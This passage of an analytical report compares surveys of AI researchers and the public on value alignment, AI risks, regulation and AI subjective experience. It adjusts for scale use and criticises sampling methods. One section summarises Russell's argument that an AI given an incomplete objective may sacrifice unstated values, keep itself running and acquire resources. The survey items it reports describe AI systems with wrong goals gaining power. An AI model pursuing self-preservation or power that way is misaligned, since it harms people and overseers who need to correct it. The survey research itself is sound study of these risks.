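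For the 2018–2019 comparison, Zhang and colleagues report no vignettes or any other check on how the two groups used the scale. Identical questionnaires would have removed the differences in wording, but they could not have shown whether "very important" meant the same to both groups. Even a good check on scale use would leave other problems, such as differences in who answered. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, propose a framework that brings together measurement bias and the other errors that can distort a comparison between groups.

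### Measuring from each group's own average

Without vignettes, a rough substitute is to compare each group's rating of an issue with that group's average rating across all the issues. If researchers give lower scores to everything, the comparison should cancel out that difference.

Across all thirteen issues, researchers' ratings average 2.40 and the public's average 2.54. Researchers rated alignment 0.05 below their own average, while the public rated it 0.01 above its own. Relative to each group's average, the gap on alignment shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.05 (using unrounded averages).

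But the item on US–China competition lowers the researchers' average. They rated it extremely low, and they read a different wording from the public's. Without that item, researchers average 2.45 and the public 2.55, and the adjusted gap on alignment is about 0.11. The table shows how leaving it out affects the gaps on some of the other issues. A minus sign again means that researchers rated the issue lower.

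| Issue | Original gap | Adjusted, all 13 issues | Adjusted, without US–China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring | −0.36 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Technological unemployment | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| **Value alignment** | **−0.20** | **−0.05** | **−0.11** |
| Cyber attacks | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Bias in criminal justice | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.16 |
| Critical AI systems failures | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.20 |

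The published averages aren't enough to calculate an exact standard error for the adjusted gaps, because each person rated five issues. For alignment, the standard error is probably still close to the original 0.067. If so, the adjusted gap is about 0.8 to 1.6 times its standard error, which is small enough to be due to chance.

It would be wrong to conclude that the disagreement has disappeared. The adjustment treats each rating as the sum of two parts:

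*rating = concern about the issue + habit of scoring high or low*

Subtracting a group's average rating removes the habit if it affects every issue equally, but it also removes the group's average level of concern. If researchers really were less worried than the public about all thirteen issues, the adjustment would erase that difference. In effect, it treats the two groups as equally concerned about AI overall, but whether they are is part of what the surveys were meant to measure.

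Some evidence suggests that the general level of a person's ratings reflects real opinions. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the Americans with computer science or engineering degrees, who rated every issue lower, were also more likely to support developing AI (56%, compared with 41% of all respondents). A habit of giving low scores would have lowered their support for AI too. Older Americans rated the issues higher and were less supportive of AI. The simplest explanation is that people who like AI see less need to manage it carefully. If ML researchers are like Americans with computing degrees, their lower average partly reflects real opinions.

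Some of it may also come from the high share of men in the researcher survey. Men made up 91% of the sample and rated issues about 0.28 points lower than other respondents, after controlling for education, country and workplace. They may have held different opinions or used the scale differently.

The adjusted gap also depends on which other issues were on the list. The gap on alignment is 0.22 when measured against autonomous vehicles alone, which researchers rated 0.02 higher than the public did. It reverses when measured against technological unemployment, with researchers 0.03 higher. The average of thirteen issues is less arbitrary than a single one, but the survey teams chose those issues because they were interesting topics in AI policy and had no reason to make them a neutral baseline. The adjustment also raises every other issue to offset the low ones, which makes researchers appear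 much more concerned than the public about critical systems failures, an item that was presented to the two groups in very different versions.

### Which comparisons hold up

The order in which researchers ranked the issues is fairly reliable, because a habit of giving low scores would lower all their ratings without changing the order. Alignment therefore still ranks below criminal justice bias, autonomous vehicles and critical failures. Its rating is within 0.1 of those for cyber attacks and unemployment, so its position relative to them could easily be due to chance.

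The public's ratings are so close together that their order is much less informative. The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship, but much of the mismatch may be noise.

Large gaps between the groups can also reflect real differences of opinion, even if the groups used the scale differently, provided that the wording matched. Hiring bias is the best example because its heading was almost the same in both surveys, and the researchers' rating was at least 0.2 points lower than the public's in every version of the calculation in the table. The gap on US–China competition is larger, and no plausible difference in scale use could explain it. But the groups rated such different descriptions that we can learn little from this gap about how far their opinions differ.

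Gaps of a tenth of a point or less, such as those on privacy, surveillance or disease diagnosis, are too small to interpret. The slider, the explanations or a slight difference in how the groups used the scale could have produced any of them.

The gap on value alignment falls between these cases. Researchers may have been about as concerned about alignment as the public was, or they may have been less concerned, by 0.2 points or somewhat more. The ratings give no good reason to think that researchers were more concerned than the public.

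## Studies that survey both groups together

In three later studies, experts and the public answered the same questions at about the same time, which removes most of the differences in wording and timing that complicate the 2018–2019 comparison. None included questions about value alignment, but they can show whether people who work on AI worry less than the public about AI in general or only about some issues.

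Pew Research Center ran the largest of the three surveys, which covered attitudes to AI in general. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked whether AI systems could come to perceive and feel, and how people should treat them if they did. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked about training data, creativity, consciousness and AI's effect on society.

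| | Pew | Dreksler and colleagues | Loakman and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Public: 12–18 August 2024. Experts: 14 August–31 October 2024 | 8–30 May 2024 | 2025 |
| Expert group | 1,013 authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, all living in the US | 582 authors from five leading AI conferences and one journal | 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI |
| Experts' response rate | About 13% of those emailed | 6.2% of those who received the email | Unknown |
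| Public | 5,410 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | 825 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies | 212 volunteers, mostly in Europe |

The expert groups differ between studies. All the researchers in the Dreksler study had published at a technical venue in 2022, and some lived outside the United States, so the study compares an international group of researchers with the American public. Pew's experts include speakers at business summits and ethics conferences. Two-thirds of them worked at universities, about a fifth worked for private companies, and 40% were students. Loakman and Lin let respondents classify themselves as practitioners or members of the public, then removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5.

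### Excitement, concern and expected effects

Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% more concerned than excited. Among the public, the figures were 11% and 51%. The remaining 38% of each group were equally excited and concerned.

Experts were also more optimistic about AI's effects. Pew found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, while 15% of experts and 35% of the public expected a negative one. Asked about themselves, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24% of the public.

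The gap between experts and the public varied by area of life. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The shares were 69% and 21% for the economy, 84% and 44% for medical care, and 61% and 24% for school education. But only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected a negative one. Few people in either group expected AI to improve the news.

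Pew's experts were mostly men (74%), half were Asian, and 40% were under 30. In the general public, men, Asian adults and young people are all more positive about AI, so the make-up of the expert group could account for some of its optimism. It can't easily account for all of it. English-speaking Asian adults were the most positive of the public groups for which Pew gives figures, and only 31% of them expected a positive effect on the country. Women were the least positive of the expert groups, at 36%. If half the experts had been women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. (Pew doesn't give figures for combinations of traits, such as young Asian men with postgraduate degrees, who might come closer to the experts.)

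Experience with the technology may explain more. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with a third of the public. Among those users, 61% of experts found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. The two groups may also have understood "AI in daily life" differently. Only 27% of the public thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, but 79% of experts thought that people in the United States did. Someone who counts spam filters and map directions as AI is judging different products from someone who thinks only of chatbots.

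Loakman and Lin also found practitioners more positive than the public, but both of their groups were much gloomier than Pew's. They asked "how do you perceive the impact of AI on society?", first in its current state and then over the long term (for example, ten years). On a five-point scale, 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public rated the current impact as negative, and 51% and 77% rated the long-term impact as negative. Given a list of areas that included healthcare, research and education, 56% of the public and 21% of practitioners saw no overall benefit in any of them.

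The difference between the groups is large. A randomly chosen practitioner in this study would have a more positive view of AI's current impact than a randomly chosen member of the public about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. By the same measure, in the 2018–2019 comparison, a member of the public would rate value alignment higher than a researcher would about 57% of the time.

Loakman and Lin compare their results with Pew's in an appendix. In their study, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% and 17% in Pew's. Pew found that majorities of experts expected benefits for medical care and the economy, while Loakman and Lin found no area in which a majority of either group considered AI a net benefit. In both studies, experts were more optimistic than the public, and inaccurate information was among the most serious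 concerns.

The appendix understates how much the two sets of results differ. Excluding neutral and unsure answers about the long term, 21% of Pew's experts and 61% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected a negative effect, compared with 67% and 89% of the public in the same studies. Loakman and Lin's practitioners were therefore almost as pessimistic as Pew's public, and the gap between the two expert groups was about as large as the gap between experts and the public.

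Several things could have caused this. Loakman and Lin ran their survey a year later, mostly in Europe, and asked about a shorter period. Their long-term question was also ambiguous, because it asked how respondents perceived the impact "to change". Someone who thought AI was harmful now but would become slightly less so could reasonably have given a positive or a negative answer. The most obvious possible cause, though, is how they recruited their respondents.

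### Volunteers from mailing lists and Reddit

Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, meaning they recruited people who were easy to reach. They sent their survey to email lists at a university, posted it on social media and asked industry contacts to pass it on. To reach more of the public, they posted it on Reddit and on SurveySwap, a website where people answer one another's surveys. They also encouraged participants to share it.

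Loakman and Lin's survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it. The respondents also weren't sampled from a list of a wider population, so a margin of error would be meaningless. Loakman and Lin report statistically significant differences between practitioners and the public on every opinion they tested. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences among these 288 people, but the results don't show that practitioners and the public in general differ by the same amount, or at all.

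Loakman and Lin don't name the Reddit communities they used, so readers can't rule out that a group with strong views skewed the public sample, though there is no evidence that this happened. For example, if someone had shared the survey link in a forum for illustrators angry about AI image generators and forty of them had responded, they would make up almost a fifth of the public sample and could have shifted its average substantially.

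Bias of this kind probably affected practitioners and the public differently, which could distort the measured gap between them. University lists and industry contacts are good ways to find practitioners, while Loakman and Lin used Reddit and SurveySwap specifically to find more of the public. Part of the apparent gap could therefore be a difference between people on a university's mailing lists and people who use Reddit.

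The public sample was also unusual. Three in ten worked in technology outside AI, and more than half of all respondents were born between 1981 and 1996. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between the technology workers and the rest of the public, so the high share of technology workers may not have skewed the results much. They acknowledge that they missed elderly people, people who don't speak fluent English and rural communities with little access to technology. It is also unclear why the public group shrank from 234 to 212, since the rule they describe for removing unqualified respondents applies only to practitioners.

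Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for surveying members of a questionnaire panel, which they say causes "a substantial response bias", and contrast this with their own international, anonymous survey. The criticism has some basis, given Pew's overall response rate of 3%. But Pew recruited its panel at random and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Loakman and Lin's survey used an open link, which has neither safeguard, and the people who follow such a link may well be more unusual than people who agree to join a panel. Where the two studies differ on the American public, Pew's figures deserve far more weight. Loakman and Lin's results are more useful as evidence that some views exist, such as the belief among people who work on AI that it is harming society.

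### Specific concerns

Pew also asked how concerned people were about seven possible problems. The table gives the shares who were extremely or very concerned. It is based on Pew's rounded figures, so some values could be off by a point. A minus sign means experts were less concerned than the public.

| Concern | Experts | US public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | +4 |
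| AI being used to impersonate people | 65% | 78% | −13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% | −6 |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |

The two groups differed by 36 points in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI, but by only about 11 points on average across the seven specific concerns, and by 5 if we leave out job loss and human connection. An expert can be excited about AI overall and still be very worried about misinformation. People have to weigh the good against the bad to answer the overall question, so experts' optimism about the benefits makes them less likely to say they are more concerned than excited, even where they see the same dangers as the public.

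The experts' answers also varied more from issue to issue, with their highest and lowest figures 45 points apart, compared with 23 for the public. Similarly, in the 2018–2019 ratings, the public rated every issue about equally, while researchers distinguished more between them. In Pew's survey, this difference can't result from showing the two groups different explanations. It also can't result only from experts tending to choose lower answers, since that would have lowered their figures for bias and inaccurate information as well.

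The two groups disagreed most clearly about job loss. Experts were less likely than the public to think that AI would reduce the number of jobs over 20 years (39% against 64%), but far more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts' lower concern about total jobs therefore doesn't come from doubt that AI can replace people. They may expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, though only 19% thought that AI would increase the total.

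The agreement on bias is a useful check on the earlier comparison, in which researchers rated bias in hiring much lower than the public did but rated bias in criminal justice about the same. Pew's question didn't specify a setting, so experts who thought of prison sentences may have answered quite differently from those who thought of job applications. The matching 55% figures wouldn't show this difference.

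Women were more worried than men, especially among the experts. For example, 45% of female experts and 35% of male experts were highly concerned about loss of human connection. The gender gap was also wide for data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. Experts drawn from a conference list with more women would therefore probably have been more worried overall.

Loakman and Lin also asked about a problem that Pew didn't list. Their question was whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among practitioners, 64% said no and 31% said yes, compared with 90% and 4% among the public.

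Loakman and Lin discuss these answers as views on copyright, but the question did not mention copyright. A respondent might object to a company training on their holiday photos for privacy reasons and have no opinion about copyright. Another might think that copyright law already allows training on public material but that asking for consent would be polite. The result shows that most people in both groups wanted companies to ask first, a broader view than opposition to the use of copyrighted work.

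Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more permissive because obtaining licences would slow down their research, and faster progress may help their careers. This is plausible, but they didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Practitioners still opposed the practice by about two to one, even though most of today's large language models depend on data collected this way.

### Control and regulation

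Pew found that similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. The similarity is partly due to the 26% of the public who chose "not sure", compared with 4% of experts. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 60% of experts and 74% of the public wanted more control. Experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% against 19%).

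Experts and the public agree more clearly on regulation. When Pew asked whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts and 58% of the public chose "not far enough". With unsure respondents excluded, the shares were 67% and 73%. Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public).

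Similar shares of experts (55%) and the public (59%) had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Experts at universities were much more sceptical than those in private companies (60% against 39%). One sceptic in industry told Pew in an interview that companies had "a ton of responsibility" but gave it less weight when deciding what to build and how fast to release it.

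Dreksler and colleagues found a much wider gap on regulation. Their statements covered only AI systems with subjective experience, and each respondent rated a random seven of the fourteen. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. Most researchers (66%) opposed government bans, whereas 41% of the public opposed them and 31% were in favour. But most researchers (78%) and most of the public (70%) rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems.

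These findings don't necessarily contradict Pew's. A researcher could fear that the government will do too little about AI in general and still see no need for immediate rules on machines that can feel, which most researchers think don't exist. Pew asked only which of two mistakes people feared more, not whether they supported a particular policy. Pew's list also included conferences on ethics, government and policy, whose speakers may well favor regulation more than researchers who write technical papers. Pew's results therefore show that experts and the public share a general worry about regulation, but their agreement may not extend to specific laws.

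### Subjective experience and moral protection

Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that a being has subjective experience if it experiences the world "from a single point of view". This includes perceiving things, such as sights and sounds, and feeling things, such as pleasure and pain. Philosophers often treat this ability as a reason to give a being moral consideration, so a mistake about which AI systems have it could be serious. People might mistreat systems that can suffer, or spend resources protecting systems that can't.

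The team invited researchers with an email that mentioned AI but not the specific topic, which should have reduced the number who took part because they already cared about AI consciousness. Each respondent then made forecasts in one of two ways. Some gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by three fixed dates. The median answers (the middle ones, with half of respondents above and half below) were:

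| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The others gave the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median year in both groups was 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%. For 90%, it was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public.

The two methods gave inconsistent long-range forecasts. Members of the public who were given fixed dates put the chance at 60% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities expected a 90% chance 25 years earlier. Part of the reason is that people given fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never", so sceptics had to name a year. Dreksler and colleagues therefore consider the fixed-probability forecasts less reliable. They also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. By this measure, researchers and the public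 didn't differ significantly.

The two groups did differ on whether any AI system would ever have subjective experience. Researchers gave a median chance of 10% that none ever would, and the public gave 25%. Opinions varied widely within each group. A quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more.

The public was more likely than researchers to think that an AI system would need subjective experience to do some jobs as well as a human. Most of the public thought so for therapists, judges and authors of complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. This difference could affect how the groups react to new systems, because people who think that a good therapist must have feelings may conclude that a good AI therapist has them.

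Both groups would want any AI systems that had subjective experience to accept duties before they received many rights. Strong majorities agreed that such systems should be accountable for their actions, treat others well and behave honestly and fairly. More people agreed than disagreed that the systems deserved some safeguards, such as respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give to pets. Support was weakest for political rights such as voting, for autonomy, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy and updates. The public was more willing than researchers to grant computing rights (49% against 35%), but the difference was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

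Both groups were divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake. They were far more supportive of protecting animals and the environment. On average, researchers would need to be about 60% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the public about 62%.

The public was more cautious than researchers about building AI systems with subjective experience. Among the public, 41% said developers should never choose to build them, compared with 17% of researchers. The public was also more likely to agree that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI systems without subjective experience (59% against 46%).

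The other two studies asked related questions, and their results differ on which group is more willing to attribute a mind to AI. In Pew's survey, 40% of the public and 25% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "think on its own" within 20 years. In Loakman and Lin's survey, practitioners were more open than the public to the idea that AI "is capable of thinking and being conscious" (an average of 2.22 against 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5). They were also more open to the possibility that AI would one day need protections similar to human rights (2.29 against 1.75), although most people in both groups rejected it.

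"Thinking", "thinking on its own" and "being conscious" are different things. A chess program thinks in one ordinary sense, and many engineers would agree without believing that it feels anything. Loakman and Lin's question combined thinking with consciousness, so a practitioner who believed that AI thinks but is not conscious might still have chosen a middling answer. Their public respondents were also hostile to AI in general and may have rejected any flattering description of it. Dreksler and colleagues gave everyone a definition and asked for probabilities, so their survey is the best evidence of the three on this question.

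### The items nearest to value alignment

No item in these studies asks how important it is to align AI with human values. Four of them come close enough to compare.

| Item | Experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years (Pew) | 20% | 35% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 55% | 59% |
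| People who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well (Pew) | 44% | 27% |
| AI developers should begin implementing safeguards now (Dreksler and colleagues) | 68% | 85% |

The question about major harm is an imperfect measure of concern about value alignment, because it measures how likely people think such harm is and also covers harm from misuse. Experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm: 46% of them considered it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. Still, half of the experts thought it at least somewhat likely, as did 67% of the public.

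Pew's question about responsible companies measures trust in AI developers. A person could think alignment is extremely important whether or not they trust companies to achieve it.

Pew asked how well AI designers take the views of six groups of people into account. This relates to the normative part of alignment, which is whose values AI systems should follow. Experts were more likely than the public to think that designers considered each group's views, but 37% to 44% of the public were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 34% of experts and 33% of the public thought designers took Black adults' views into account well, compared with 91% and 67% for White adults. Experts therefore saw a much larger imbalance in whose views shape AI. But the answers don't show whether either population considers this a priority, because the question was only about how well designers do it.

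The item on safeguards is the most similar overall to the 2018–2019 item, because both are about whether a particular group of people should act on safety. The results are also similar, with most of both groups in favour and support higher among the public. However, the safeguards item appeared among statements about AI systems with subjective experience, and it didn't specify the risks or who faced them. Dreksler and colleagues point out that some respondents may have wanted to protect people from AI, and others to protect the AI systems themselves. Protecting AI systems has little to do with alignment.

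These results make it plausible that researchers, if asked again, would still rate value alignment somewhat lower than the public does. They don't allow a confident prediction, because the gap Pew found between experts and the public varies so much by subject. Experts were 31 points less concerned about job loss but no less concerned about bias, and the three studies don't show which of these alignment would resemble.

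## What machine-learning researchers say about alignment in their own surveys

The joint studies had no question about alignment, but some surveys of researchers alone did. AI Impacts, a research group, asked ML researchers about it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Without responses from the public, these surveys can't show whether researchers care less than the public does, but they do show how researchers' opinions changed. They also separate how important researchers think the problem is from how urgent they think it is, whereas the 2019 ratings combined the two.

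### Russell's argument

In each survey, respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Russell argues that designers may leave something people care about out of a system's objective, and that a capable system can then sacrifice it. Suppose a city tells an AI system to minimise delivery times and forgets to mention noise. The system may send lorries past bedrooms all night. Russell sums up the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He adds that such a system would have reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

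AI Impacts then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem was compared with others in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 answers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) added those from 2022 and 2023. In an earlier version of the second article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called the subject "the alignment problem". It is much closer to what specialists mean by alignment than the 2018–2019 item about "safe, trustworthy" systems.

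In 2016, 11% of respondents said value alignment was not a real problem, and 19% said it was not an important one. It was moderately important to 31% and important to 34%, while 5% considered it among the most important problems in the field. The table shows how the shares choosing the highest ratings changed.

| Respondents who said the problem was… | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | about 20% | 13% |
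| Very important, or among the most important | 39% | over half | 54% |
| Much harder than other problems in AI | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Harder or much harder | 33% | over half | 57% |

The rise since 2016 is probably too large to be due to chance. If about as many people answered these questions as answered the surveys' question on safety research (167 in 2016 and 1,329 in 2023), the increase from 39% to 54% is nearly four times its standard error. The 2017 paper gives the second-highest answer as "an important problem", while the 2025 article gives it as "very important" for all three years. If the 2016 respondents saw the weaker phrase, it would have been easier to choose, and the true rise would be larger.

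Most of the change came before ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, the share choosing the highest answer fell from about 20% to 13%, even though AI risk received far more public attention in that period. Under the same assumption about numbers, that fall is between two and three times its standard error, so it may be real. Researchers also became slightly less likely to predict extremely good or extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI.

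In 2016, 70% of respondents considered the alignment problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. By 2022, 27% thought it was more valuable, but in 2023 respondents still did not generally think the problem deserved priority over others.

These positions are compatible, since someone can believe that a problem will matter enormously in forty years and that nobody can do much about it yet. The 2018–2019 item covered only the next ten years, so a researcher who considered alignment vital but distant would have had good reason to choose a low score.

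Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive can't explain the growing support for work on alignment, at least up to 2022. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. In 2022, the date was 2060. Over the same period, the share who thought alignment more valuable to work on than other problems roughly tripled. One possible cause is that researchers had seen more systems that did what their developers had asked for instead of what the developers wanted.

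All these figures come from respondents who had just read an argument for taking the problem seriously, written by a well-known member of their field, with no reply from a critic. This may have raised the ratings, but it should affect the trend less, since respondents read the argument in every survey.

### Wrong goals compared with other dangers

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Two of these developments involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals gain so much power that people have less say in decisions.

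The catastrophe ranked seventh, and the loss of human decision-making tenth, by the number of researchers who chose "extreme concern". More than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

In the 2019 survey, researchers also rated value alignment below several more familiar problems. The 2023 survey used different questions and a different list, and its descriptions named specific harms, but wrong goals still ranked in the lower half. This is some evidence that vague wording was not the only reason alignment ranked low in 2019.

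Grace and colleagues point out that people could worry about a development because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't distinguish between the two. Another question in the same survey gives some evidence about likelihood. Respondents were asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. According to the earlier version of the article, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the typical respondent considered less likely than not.

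Researchers may therefore have accepted that AI systems would pursue their objectives in surprising ways, but doubted that they would seek control. The evidence for this is indirect. An unexpected way to achieve a goal can be harmless, like a brilliant chess move, so researchers could agree with that statement without accepting Russell's conclusion.

In 2023, 55% of the researchers said that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. Many of them would presumably have explained any gap between their views and the public's in the same way. But a majority also called Russell's problem very important, which shows that people can understand the field and still be concerned about alignment.

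### Support for more AI safety research

Zhang and colleagues asked in a 2019 survey whether AI safety research should have a higher priority, and AI Impacts asked the same question in its surveys in three other years.

| Survey | How it defined AI safety research | Wanted more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Research mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks | 47–49% |
| 2019 | Research to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions | 68% |
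| 2022 | As in 2016 | 68% |
| 2023 | As in 2016, with an extra example for half the respondents | 70% |

The 2016 figure varies by a point or two between publications, which makes no difference to the trend. In the original paper, 35% of respondents wanted "more" priority and 12% "much more", which adds up to 47%, but the text gives 48%. The 2025 article gives 49%. Rounding could explain the 48%, but not the 49%.

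The definition of AI safety is a bigger problem. AI Impacts told respondents that it meant research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. Its examples were making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits.

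Zhang and colleagues' definition described something closer to good engineering. A researcher who builds medical imaging software and regards talk of human extinction as science fiction has good reason to want more work on robustness, because a system that fails on scans from an unfamiliar machine is a bad product. But if she reads "long-term existential risks" in a list of examples, she may well prefer the current level of funding. She could therefore have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing her mind. AI Impacts notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 survey changed many of the earlier questions.

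This makes the rise between 2016 and 2019 unreliable, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 2016 and 2022, because AI Impacts used its own definition in both years. With 167 and 263 respondents, a rise of about 20 points is roughly four times its standard error. Researchers did become more supportive of safety research over those six years, but we can't tell whether most of the change had happened by 2019.

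In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether the examples affected responses by giving half of the respondents a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost the same answers. This is some evidence that small changes to the list matter little, but it doesn't show the effect of replacing the whole description, as Zhang and colleagues had done.

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are too close to show any further change. Views could have changed even if the figures had stayed the same, because researchers were asked how much priority safety research should get relative to the present. If the field did more safety research each year, a researcher who answered "more" in both surveys was asking for a larger total the second time.

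Support for safety research doesn't necessarily mean concern about alignment, since the definitions of safety research also cover policy work and robustness to unfamiliar inputs. Still, two-thirds of respondents to the 2019 survey wanted more safety research, and the value alignment rating of 2.35 comes from the same survey. It's hard to call these researchers complacent, even if they rate alignment lower than the public does.

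Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers, but not the public, about limits on their own work. Not counting those with milder objections, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack human targets without a person's direct control. Reviewing papers for possible harms before publication was supported by 59%. Such a review would take up researchers' time and could block their papers, so supporting it is a bigger commitment than calling an issue important. Neither question was about alignment. Most opponents of autonomous weapons, for example, would presumably object even to one that did exactly what its commander wanted.

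### The worries that researchers name themselves

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This avoided giving respondents a list of issues, which would have reminded them of problems they might never have mentioned. The team surveyed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. This group is wider than authors at top ML conferences, as it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

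The team at University College London read the 3,718 answers to the open question and assigned each to up to three of about fifty categories. The table shows the most common categories, followed by those closest to alignment.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
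| … | |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that few respondents were most worried about existential risk, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". One respondent, for example, was worried about how people use much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent system going rogue.

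The ranking depends heavily on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control shared ninth place with privacy, regulation and the performance of AI systems. Combined with existential risk, alignment and control would have reached up to 7.4%, slightly more than jobs. Adding the other three related categories could have raised the total to as much as 12%, more than any single category in the table. These totals would be lower if some answers belonged to more than one of the combined categories. But other worries can be combined too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However we group the answers, researchers worried more about how people use AI than about what AI systems might do on their own.

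The 4% and the 54% who had called Russell's problem very important a year earlier come from different kinds of question. An open question measures which worry comes to mind first, while a rating measures how much people care once someone has raised the subject. The 2018–2019 comparison used ratings, so we can't use the open answers to tell whether its gap has closed or widened. They do suggest that the high ratings for alignment depend partly on a questionnaire bringing it up.

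O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers to forecast the future, as AI Impacts does, treats them as having privileged access to it. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their criticism is strongest against the questions about the probability of human extinction. It is weaker against the question about Russell's argument, where ML researchers are judging a problem in their own field. But AI Impacts chose which argument to explain, and respondents who had first read the case against worrying about alignment might well have given lower ratings.

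About half of the London respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Those who agreed were more likely than those who didn't to name alignment or existential risk as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

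### Items matched to surveys of the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues copied some of their questions from 2023 surveys of the British public, mainly one by the Office for National Statistics. The researchers they surveyed lived in 92 countries, but those in the UK did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue.

| Answer | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
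| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
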